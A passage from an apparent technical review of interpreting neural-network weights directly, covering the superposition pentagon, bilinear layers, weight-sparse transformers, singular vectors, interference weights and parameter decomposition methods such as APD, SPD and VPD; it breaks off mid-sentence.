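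Not every network that solves modular addition arranges the numbers in circles, either. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% passed their strict test for circular embeddings, and among deeper ones the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms behind these shapes. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless calls the circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

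### Five features in a plane

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks whose features they knew because they had generated them. In one experiment the input x is a list of five numbers, each representing one feature. Each number is zero 95% of the time and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W with two rows and five columns compresses the list into two numbers, and the network tries to recover the original from them:

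x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. If features are active most of the time, such a network represents two of them at right angles and drops the rest. If they are rarely active and equally important, it represents all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

The entries of WᵀW are the inner products between these directions. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and for columns of length 1 their inner product is cos 72° = 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with inner product cos 144° = −0.81. Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. The outputs for the five features, numbered around the pentagon, are then:

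| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU, no bias | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After the ReLU, no bias | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| After the ReLU, bias −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the ReLU, columns 20% longer, bias −0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes only the negative interference. Removing the positive interference requires a negative bias, which also weakens the feature that is present. Longer columns can compensate for this, but the correction is exact only for a feature at full strength. With the settings in the last row, a feature of strength 0.5 comes out as 0.28. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained had a slightly negative bias, as a compromise, and columns of matching length.

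The same inner products show where the network fails. If features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1 and there is no bias, the network outputs 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for each. For feature 2, which is absent, it outputs 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. But two or more features are active on only about 2% of inputs.

Elhage and colleagues found similar shapes in a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Each feature in a shape has a fixed fraction of a dimension, which is two fifths in a pentagon. They thought this neat geometry was probably at least partly specific to their toy model. Even in the small network, making one feature rarer than the others first distorts the pentagon, then collapses it into two opposite pairs and drops the fifth feature.

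The pentagon is easy to read because we already know which input each column of W represents. The network's designers chose the five inputs, so we only need the weights to learn how they are arranged. The known answer also makes the network a useful test for methods meant to split parameters into mechanisms, since such a method should find five parts.

### Layers that are exactly quadratic

In both networks above, the ReLU is the obstacle to reading the weights. One solution is to build networks without it. Many current language models use gated MLP layers, which compute two sets of neurons, apply a nonlinear function to one set, and multiply the two sets entry by entry. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function, so its neuron a computes (wₐ · x)(vₐ · x), where wₐ and vₐ are its two rows of weights.

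Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show how to analyse such a layer exactly. Choose a direction in the output, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5, and let cₐ be the amount that neuron a adds along it per unit of activation. The layer's total output in that direction is

Σₐ cₐ(wₐ · x)(vₐ · x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₐ cₐwₐvₐᵀ

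Averaging Q with its transpose leaves this value unchanged and makes the matrix symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, so the output becomes

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ · x)²

This is a sum of terms that each respond to one direction in the input, and it equals the original computation on every input. It also removes some of the arbitrariness of the weights, because reordering the neurons, or multiplying wₐ by 10 and dividing vₐ by 10, does not change Q.

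For example, a single neuron that multiplies two inputs, x₁x₂, has eigenvalues ½ and −½, and the formula becomes

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the second term is 0 and the output is 1. A pair of large eigenvalues with opposite signs can therefore indicate a logical "and".

Pearce and colleagues first applied this to small networks that classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The embedding weights turn each eigenvector into a picture. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, at slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom of the digit. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues were less intuitive, though some matched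 shapes that a 5 does not have. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

The method also recovered a rule that Pearce and colleagues could check. In a public interpretability challenge, a network had to output "true" if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. A bilinear network trained on this task had a single large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the target. One eigenvector can cover both cases because the target and its negative give dot products of opposite sign, and squaring makes both positive. This found the rule but did not explain the network in the original challenge, which was not bilinear.

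Training affected how readable the eigenvectors were. In networks trained without added noise, they were concentrated on stray pixels near the edges of the image, which suggested overfitting. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design, without running the network, a pattern for the outer edge of the image that made the network misclassify digits. Adding noise during training produced eigenvectors that looked more like digits.

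The method needs output directions with a clear meaning. The class scores provide these in a one-layer classifier, but in the middle of a language model they have to come from another source. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, which depend on data. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, they found a circuit that combines a negation such as "not" with a negative word to predict positive words. Like the "and" example, it had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. They chose this circuit as a clear example, but in larger models too, two eigenvectors approximated most features with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active.

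Bilinear layers sacrifice little performance. Pearce and colleagues found equal loss for equal training time and slightly higher loss for equal data. But *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that gated layers remain the default in deployed models and that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. The claim about training from scratch may be too strong, since *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), a forerunner of the work by Pearce and colleagues, reports converting language models to bilinear layers by fine-tuning. Depth is a more serious difficulty. The same work finds that tracing eigenvectors back through the layers multiplies their number by the model's width at each layer.

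*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the idea to whole transformers by making attention bilinear too. The entire model is then a polynomial in its inputs, and the paper compares models through each model's coefficients, which form one large tensor. For deep models this tensor is too big to write out, but it can be split into smaller tensors that still allow some calculations on the whole. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) instead leaves the original model unchanged and trains a separate bilinear network on its activations. The weights of this network describe curved shapes in the activations, but the paper doesn't test by ablation whether the original model uses those shapes.

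### Transformers with most weights at zero

Weights can also be made readable by setting most of them to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Sparsity also gives individual coordinates of the residual stream a meaning that they lack in many ordinary transformers, because rotating the stream would make the zero weights nonzero.

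To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task when every other component was frozen at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with equal loss on the training data. Removing only the circuit from a model badly damaged performance on that circuit's task.

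The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the model in total, so Gao and colleagues think it might be possible to trace the circuit without knowing the task.

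A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and another head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this explanation is right, the average should become too small in a very long list, and the model should close a nested list with a single bracket. The full model made this mistake. So did dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a related method. But the circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced it without examples of the task.

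Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match dense models' efficiency. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, reports the same limit. Gao and colleagues have also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. In two examples, changing a feature in the sparse model and mapping the change to the dense model shifted the dense model's prediction in the expected direction.

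The models may not actually use these small circuits. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' computations. The search favors any small set of components that gets the answers right, which may differ from the set the model uses when all its components are active. Gao and colleagues say that freezing components at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The long-list failure is stronger evidence for the bracket circuit, because it appeared in the unmodified model.

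In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started from single nonzero weights in MLP layers rather than from chosen tasks. They set each weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for where the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. For a rule to count as good, restoring the weight had to recover at least 75% of its effect in the first case and no more than 25% in the second, reliably on new text.

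By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues were interpretable, compared with 0.4% in the dense model Pythia-70m. Those two models learned from different text, so a fairer comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, trained on the same stories. There the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity helps, but even in the best model, most nonzero weights had no short rule that passed. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

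### What made these weights readable

In all four cases, researchers could tell which directions to look at before they interpreted the weights. The circles appear after a Fourier transform, a natural choice for a task with a repeating structure. In the pentagon network, the features were the inputs. To use the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer, researchers must already know what some output direction means. A compute-intensive training method gave the sparse transformers meaningful coordinates. The first two networks had tasks that people fully understood, and the other two had architectures or training chosen to make them legible, but an ordinary language model has neither advantage.

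## Why are the weights of ordinary language models hard to read?

Tokens are the only units in an ordinary language model whose meaning we know in advance, so the first attempts to read the weights translated them into words.

### Translating weights into words

Multiplying a direction in the residual stream by the unembedding matrix gives one score per token, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the direction means. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to all the weight matrices of GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters). For some attention heads, they listed the 50 pairs of tokens that the OV product connects most strongly. Some heads paired words by gender or geography, and others joined parts of words. They also compared the top 100 tokens for the direction that each MLP neuron reads with the top 100 for the direction it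 writes. In the printed examples, both lists were often about the same topic, such as months or media.

These examples are not typical of the model. Dar and colleagues picked the heads by hand from 384 and drew the neurons from the roughly 5% whose two lists shared at least 15 tokens. Their comparison of two BERT models trained from different random starts is stronger evidence. When they translated both models' weights into the shared vocabulary, each layer of one model tended to match the same layer of the other, but the matches looked random without the translation.

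Dar and colleagues also translated single rows and columns of the matrices inside a head. Those depend on the head's arbitrary choice of basis, so a list of words for one of them could change without any change in the model. The singular value decomposition avoids this problem. It writes any matrix M as a sum of simple parts,

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the singular value decomposition of M takes the input's component along a direction vᵢ, multiplies it by a positive number σᵢ (the singular value), and outputs the result along a direction uᵢ. The vᵢ are all perpendicular, and so are the uᵢ. If the singular values are all different, M determines these singular vectors, except that both vectors in a pair can change sign together. For attention heads, researchers decompose the products QᵀK and OV, which don't depend on the choice of basis inside the head.

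Other researchers soon translated the singular vectors of GPT-2's OV and MLP matrices into words by listing the tokens nearest to each vector. Many vectors in the later layers gave coherent lists, and one had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. Random matrices gave no such lists. The method worked poorly in the early layers and failed on the query-key matrices, possibly because those matrices often match tokens by position or grammar instead of topic. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) argues that the nearest tokens capture only part of a vector's meaning. The paper instead describes each singular vector in CLIP, a model that links images and text, as a combination of a few concepts.

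### Do singular vectors match features?

A matrix's singular vectors can't all match features in superposition, because singular vectors have to be perpendicular and those features are not. Suppose a matrix copies two features whose directions, f₁ and f₂, are 60 degrees apart, so that M = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ. Its singular vectors point along f₁ + f₂, with singular value 1.5, and f₁ − f₂, with singular value 0.5, and neither direction is a feature. For the five features arranged in a pentagon, the two singular values are equal, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane could serve as the singular vectors.

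*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) explains why attention heads may be easier to read. Suppose a head should attend from one token to another exactly when the first contains feature x and the second contains feature y. A query-key product proportional to xyᵀ does this, and its only singular vectors with a nonzero singular value are x and y. The paper proves that a trained head takes this form if the model's features are spread evenly in all directions. In toy networks with known features, a head's singular vectors also matched many pairs of features at once. The features that mattered to the head became nearly perpendicular to the others during training. When a head had more such features than dimensions, some features had to share dimensions.

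No one knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested their theory indirectly. If singular vectors match features, a few of them should account for each strong attention score. The researchers studied heads in the language model Pythia-160M that earlier work had linked to choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. One to four singular vectors were typically enough. When they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, this sparsity disappeared, so a few large singular values alone could not explain it.

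The largest contributions often came from the smallest singular values, so looking only at the top few vectors can miss what a head does. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) supports this with a different method, comparing the singular values of matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with those expected of random matrices. Some types of matrix stayed close to the random ones, but others differed from them among both their largest and their smallest singular values. Wherever they differed, the singular vectors overlapped considerably with the main directions of the model's activations.

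### Units that serve several purposes

Singular vectors also show why a whole attention head is a poor unit of explanation. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) scaled each singular direction in GPT-2 small by a number between 0 and 1, and trained these numbers to preserve the model's predictions on a task while turning off as many directions as possible. For sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", about 9% of the directions were enough for an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. On a task about comparing numbers, only 5% of the directions remained, but the exact-match score was 0.33.

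One attention head important for the name task does several things. Its largest singular direction responds to the first token of any text, its seventh separates names from actions, and its 28th picks out names. Ahmad and colleagues found these roles by running the model on prompts, not from the weights alone. They acknowledge having no formal reason to expect each direction to be a meaningful unit.

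In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe what the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B respond to, then scored how well each description predicted which text the vector responds to. Many descriptions scored zero. Cho and colleagues warn that even high scores prove little, because the same procedure can produce plausible labels for random directions, as Heap and colleagues had found, so they also tested some vectors by ablation. In one head, a pair of singular vectors directs attention from holiday-related words to words for seasonal events, so that a later "pumpkin" picks up information from "Halloween". Setting that pair's singular value to zero weakened this attention. Another pair in the same head responds to places of origin.

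For MLP layers, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* treats singular vectors as detectors of input patterns, each paired with a vector describing its effect on the output. It reports finding the main pathways in GPT-2 models orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a sparse autoencoder or transcoder. The method also avoids the approximation error that a second network would add. But the layer's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a singular direction that combines many neurons does not pass through it as a unit.

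### Connections through a narrow channel

Even if the features were perfect, the connections between them would still be hard to read, because they pass through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Multiplying the matrices between two sets of units, such as features or tokens, gives the virtual weights that connect them. With 4,096 units on each side of a 256-dimensional stream, there are about 16.8 million virtual weights, but only 2.1 million numbers determine them. Training therefore cannot set each virtual weight separately, so some end up irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. These are called interference weights. The word lists above show large virtual weights from a direction to the tokens, so some of their entries may be interference.

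In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the problem in a case where they knew which weights were useful. They reinterpreted the network behind the pentagon as a circuit that should connect each feature only to itself, so any connection between different features is interference. They then trained two networks from different random starts, each representing 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

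In this simple case, the useful weights are also the large ones, so discarding small weights would almost solve the problem. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder example, a network that represents 128 features in 16 dimensions and has to imitate a more complicated set of connections. In this network, the useful and interfering weights overlapped in size.

Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. One compares each weight with the value it would have if the connections did not have to share dimensions. The other depends on whether removing the weight increases the loss. Both take a lot of computation to apply to a large model, so they also tried simpler measures, such as a weight's average effect on its target. These were more promising for finding the weights that account for most of the benefit than for finding every useful weight. They call this work very preliminary.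 They suspect that alignment research can mostly ignore interference weights, but are not fully convinced, and they mention a hypothesis that such weights help cause adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail).

### Writing out a small language model in full

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a residual stream of width 256 and 2.9 million parameters in total. It has no normalisation, so every direct path through it is a fixed product of matrices. Its inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and its outputs are scores for the same 4,096 tokens. Because the MLP neurons serve several purposes, Turner and colleagues replaced them with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, and added back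 the transcoder's error. They then computed every virtual weight between these units.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to output scores | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions to features | 21.0 million |
| Features to output scores | 16.8 million |
| Tokens and positions to output scores, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions to features, through attention | 83.9 million |
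| Pairs of tokens or positions, setting attention scores | 104.9 million |
| Total | 331.4 million |

The expanded model computes the same function as the original, but it has more than a hundred times as many weights, and many of them look strange. For example, the training text includes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text.

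### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. They estimate the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight as

effectiveness = ½ E[aᵀFa], where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here a lists what the weight adds to each token's score, p lists the model's probabilities, and E is the average over the text. F is again the Fisher information matrix, but for changes in the output scores instead of changes in the parameters. If a weight w affects only the score of token j, the formula reduces to

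½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation of the unit that the weight comes from. A weight therefore has little effect if its source is rarely active or if its target is never a plausible next token. Suppose that s = 1, and compare a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 with a weight of 0.5 to a token with probability 0.3. Their effectiveness is 0.0002 and 0.026, so the smaller weight has about 130 times as much effect.

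A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when it is removed. For a weight to a single token j, removing it changes the loss by

log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw)))

plus sw whenever j is the correct next token. In the example, removing the weight of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.37 when its token is correct and lowers it by 0.13 when it is not. The weight is therefore helpful if the token is correct more than about a quarter of the time. When j is never correct, the extra sw never applies, so removing a positive weight always lowers the loss. This is why the weight from "IN" to "utions" must be harmful.

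The harm is tiny, because other paths through the model push the score of "utions" down far enough to keep its probability very low. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, the top two led to "T" and "E", and the next few also led to plausible endings in capitals.

### What the large weights mean

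Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, so large weights can be misleading. A feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest output weights on Arabic-script tokens, where they are ineffective or harmful. But a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights on the Chinese full stop and on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these are helpful.

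Another feature responds to line breaks in code, but its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, which wrongly suggests that it tracks position. Position also reaches the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two inputs add up to a nearly constant amount. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead picks out those from line breaks and spaces. Attention sends the feature a similar signal at both kinds of token, and strong negative weights from spaces keep it from responding to spaces.

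One pass through the text is enough to compute effectiveness for all the virtual weights. Helpfulness takes much more computation because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so Turner and colleagues estimated it for random samples of weights, using a billion tokens. The most effective weights in each family were all helpful, and the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed. In a sample of 7,765 weights, the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones. Interference therefore hurts the model little, even though it makes the weights much harder to read.

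Many of the virtual weights can be removed with little effect on the loss. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the same number of weights by size raised it far more. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, the model's predictions became much worse.

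A better way to score weights would probably not help much. About 48% of the sampled weights had positive average helpfulness, and tens of percent still did when Turner and colleagues counted only statistically clear cases. Most of these weights help very little. Keeping 90% of the total benefit in the sample would take 2.4% of the weights, but that is still about 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%. These figures assume that the effects of removing weights are additive, which may not be true.

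### Would other units give a shorter description?

Turner and colleagues suspect that the description is long because tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. For example, suppose that each of 100 tokens that end a word makes each of 100 tokens that begin a word more likely. Writing this rule token by token takes 10,000 virtual weights. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes only 201 weights, with 100 into the first unit, one between the two, and 100 out of the second. Testing the weights one at a time could not reveal this shorter version, because all 10,000 are helpful and would rightly be kept.

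This shows how better units could help, but not that they exist for this model. Turner and colleagues did not find better units, but they had reason to think their own could be improved, because some of the transcoder's features still responded to several unrelated things and the four attention heads probably did too. The model was also very small, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so a larger or better-trained model might have a different share of helpful weights.

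In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Anthropic's earlier work on tracing circuits avoided this problem by studying one prompt at a time, which leaves out every connection whose source feature is inactive on that prompt. But an explanation of one prompt does not describe what the model does on others.

Other methods learn the units from the parameters themselves by splitting weight matrices into subcomponents. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference there, because subcomponents in different layers also have to communicate through the residual stream. Olah and colleagues point out another difficulty for methods that treat weights as sums of separate parts. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 is enough, but adding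 a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4.

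## How can a network's parameters be split into mechanisms?

Parameter decomposition writes a network's parameter vector as a sum of parts and uses training to search for parts that each do one job. It assumes that a network uses only a small share of what it has learned on any one input. For example, removing the weights that help a language model translate Greek should not change its output on a page of Python code.

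### Four requirements

Researchers have developed three main versions of the method since January 2025: attribution-based (APD), stochastic (SPD) and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced VPD and set four requirements for the parts:

- The parts add up to the network's original weights.
- Each input needs as few parts as possible.
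- Any subset of the parts that includes the needed ones gives the same output as the whole network.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

Without the first requirement, the parts could belong to a different network that gives the same outputs. Without the second, every weight could be its own part. Those parts would be simple, but almost all of them would be in use all the time. The third excludes a less obvious kind of false explanation, which a later example shows. Without the last, the whole network could count as a single part that explains every input.

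### Five parts from a matrix of rank two

The pentagon network, which stores five features in a plane, has a known answer, because each column wᵢ of its matrix W belongs to one feature. Let eᵢ be the input in which feature i is 1 and the others are 0. Then

W = w₁e₁ᵀ + w₂e₂ᵀ + w₃e₃ᵀ + w₄e₄ᵀ + w₅e₅ᵀ

Each part is a copy of W with every column but one set to zero, so it reads one input and writes to one direction. If only feature 1 is active, the other four parts multiply zeros and add nothing to the compressed vector.

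The network then uses the transpose of W to recover the features, and here the parts overlap. With only feature 1 active at full strength, part 2 produces 0.31 for feature 2. If the bias is −0.31, the ReLU turns this into zero, and the output stays zero if part 2 is halved or missing. This input therefore needs only part 1. If features 1 and 3 are both active, the network wrongly outputs 0.31 for feature 2. Removing part 2 would correct this error, so an accurate account of what the network does on that input has to include part 2 as well.

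The singular value decomposition can't produce these five parts, because it splits a rank-two matrix into only two. Both would be in use whenever any feature was active. If each feature is active 5% of the time, an input with at least one active feature has 1.1 active features on average, so the five-part split usually uses just one part for such an input.

### APD: choosing the parts by their gradients

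Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced APD. It starts with random parts P₁, P₂ and so on, each as large as the whole network, and trains them to add up to the network's weights θ. For each input, it runs the network and estimates how much each part matters from the gradient of the output f:

f(θ) − f(θ − P) ≈ ∇f · P

The method keeps the k parts with the largest estimated effects, runs the network again with only those parts, and trains them to reproduce the original output. A further penalty favours simple parts. Braun and colleagues measure a part's simplicity by the total rank of its matrices. Rank changes in jumps, so training instead penalises the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power between 0 and 1.

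On the pentagon network, APD found five parts whose directions almost exactly matched the columns of W, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but the parts were about 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect this is because the simplicity penalty, which shrinks singular values, conflicts with reproducing the output.

APD also had more serious problems. Each part takes as much memory to store as the whole network. The gradient is also accurate only for small changes, and removing a part can be a large change. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 10, so that the first gets 0.99995 of the attention. The gradient predicts that removing this difference would lower that proportion by about 0.0005, but it would fall to 0.5.

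The choice of k was another weakness, because the right number of parts is unknown in a real network. Sharkey, one of the method's developers, told Filan in a June 2025 interview (*Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*) that the team had searched for values of k that gave the known mechanisms. The experiments therefore show that APD can represent the right answer, but they are weak evidence that it could find an unknown one.

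### SPD: testing the parts by random removal

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller parts than APD. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction v and writes to one direction u. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, an APD part stores about 2.4 million numbers, while a subcomponent stores 3,840. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, as the pentagon network requires.

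SPD also replaces the gradient estimate and the fixed k with a learned causal importance. For each subcomponent, a tiny network takes as input how strongly the current activations point along v, and outputs an importance g from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent must stay whole. If g is 0.3, removing up to 70% of it should do no harm, and if g is 0, any amount can be removed.

Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a random number between its predicted importance g and 1, then comparing the output with the original. If the output changes, training adjusts the subcomponents and raises the importances. A separate penalty pushes all the importances down, so they should stay high only for subcomponents whose removal would change the output.

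This change fixed several faults. SPD has no k to choose, although the strength of the importance penalty still needs tuning. Almost every subcomponent receives a training signal on every input, while APD trained only the selected k. The penalty applies to the importances rather than the size of the weights, so it no longer pushes parts to be short. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents for the pentagon matrix, five matched its columns in direction and to within about 1% in length. The other 15 shrank almost to nothing.

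### Two subcomponents, one mechanism

SPD also succeeded on a network that APD could not decompose correctly. Bushnaq and colleagues put a two-by-two identity matrix I in the middle of the pentagon network:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

The identity matrix I does the same thing to all five features, so it should count as one mechanism. But it has rank two and each subcomponent has rank one, so SPD split it into two subcomponents, both of which are used on almost every input. Only their sum is a mechanism. The choice of pair is arbitrary, because ppᵀ + qqᵀ equals I for any two perpendicular unit vectors p and q.

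If we split the identity matrix into five parts, one for each feature, the natural parts add up to too much. Each part, wᵢwᵢᵀ, reads feature i's direction and writes it back unchanged. For a pentagon with columns of length 1, the five parts add up to 2.5I instead of I. Olah and colleagues raised a similar difficulty with a single weight that doubles two features. In both cases, the network has one shared operation, and the split counts it once per feature.

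Methods that learn a dictionary of features can keep splitting such an operation into finer pieces as the dictionary grows. Braun and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition avoids this because its parts have to add up to the original weights. guydar notes in *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc* that this rule is too weak on its own. Adding a sixth part, −1.5I, brings the total back to I, and the decomposition can then label this filler as unneeded on every input.

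### The lookup table

The general version of this trick uses a separate part for every training input. Each part gives the right output for its own input when used alone, and has an importance of 0 on all other inputs. A filler part makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition needs only one part per input, but it is just a table of inputs and outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that one can construct its parts without looking inside the network.

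The requirement about subsets rules this out. It is not enough that the output stays the same when all the unneeded parts are absent. It also has to stay the same when some are present, or partly present. The six-part version of the identity matrix fails this test. If only feature 1 is active, the middle matrix receives w₁ and should return w₁:

| Parts present | Result |
|---|---|
| Part 1 | w₁ |
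| All six parts | w₁ |
| Parts 1 and 2 | w₁ + 0.31w₂ |
| Part 1 and the filler | −0.5w₁ |

The result is right when only the needed part is present and when every part is present, but wrong when the needed part is present with only some of the others. Random removal would therefore expose the false parts. It also limits the importance function, which could otherwise carry out part of the computation itself by switching on a suitable part for each input.

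The stricter test lets researchers combine explanations of different inputs. Suppose one set of parts explains input A and another explains input B. If adding unneeded parts never matters, the two sets together still give the right output on both inputs. Researchers could then build up an account of a whole type of behaviour from single examples. The test also sensibly counts two parts as important when they cancel each other out. If one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output.

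### VPD: searching for the worst removal

Random removal was enough for toy networks but not for language models. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with random removal alone, a deliberate search could find combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal made the output worse than random. Random tests rarely find such combinations. For example, if only one on-off pattern of 20 parts makes the output fail, a random test will hit that pattern about once in a million tries.

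VPD splits each weight matrix W into subcomponents and a remainder Δ:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

The remainder makes the sum exact. A penalty on its squared entries keeps it small, and its importance is fixed at 0, so the network should work without it on every input.

A transformer trained alongside the subcomponents reads the activations entering all the matrices and predicts an importance g_c for every subcomponent at every token. SPD's tiny networks each saw only one number, although whether a subcomponent matters can depend on what later layers do with its output. For each subcomponent, VPD then picks a number r_c between 0 and 1 and computes the mask

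m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

With an importance of 0.2, for example, the mask can be anything from 0.2 to 1, and r_c = 0.5 gives 0.6. The masked matrix is

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ + r_Δ Δ

where r_Δ is the remainder's own number between 0 and 1. VPD runs the network with these masked matrices and measures the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones. It does this for random values of r and for values chosen to do as much damage as possible. To find the damaging values, it repeatedly moves them in the direction that increases the divergence, keeping them between 0 and 1. Training then changes the subcomponents and importances to reduce both divergences.

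The minimality penalty is the sum of g_cᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, which makes the early stages easier to train. At p = 0.4 it adds 0.4, so small importances tend to fall to zero.

VPD's frequency penalty addresses a different fault. Two unrelated circuits can write the same direction u, and their sum is still a rank-one matrix:

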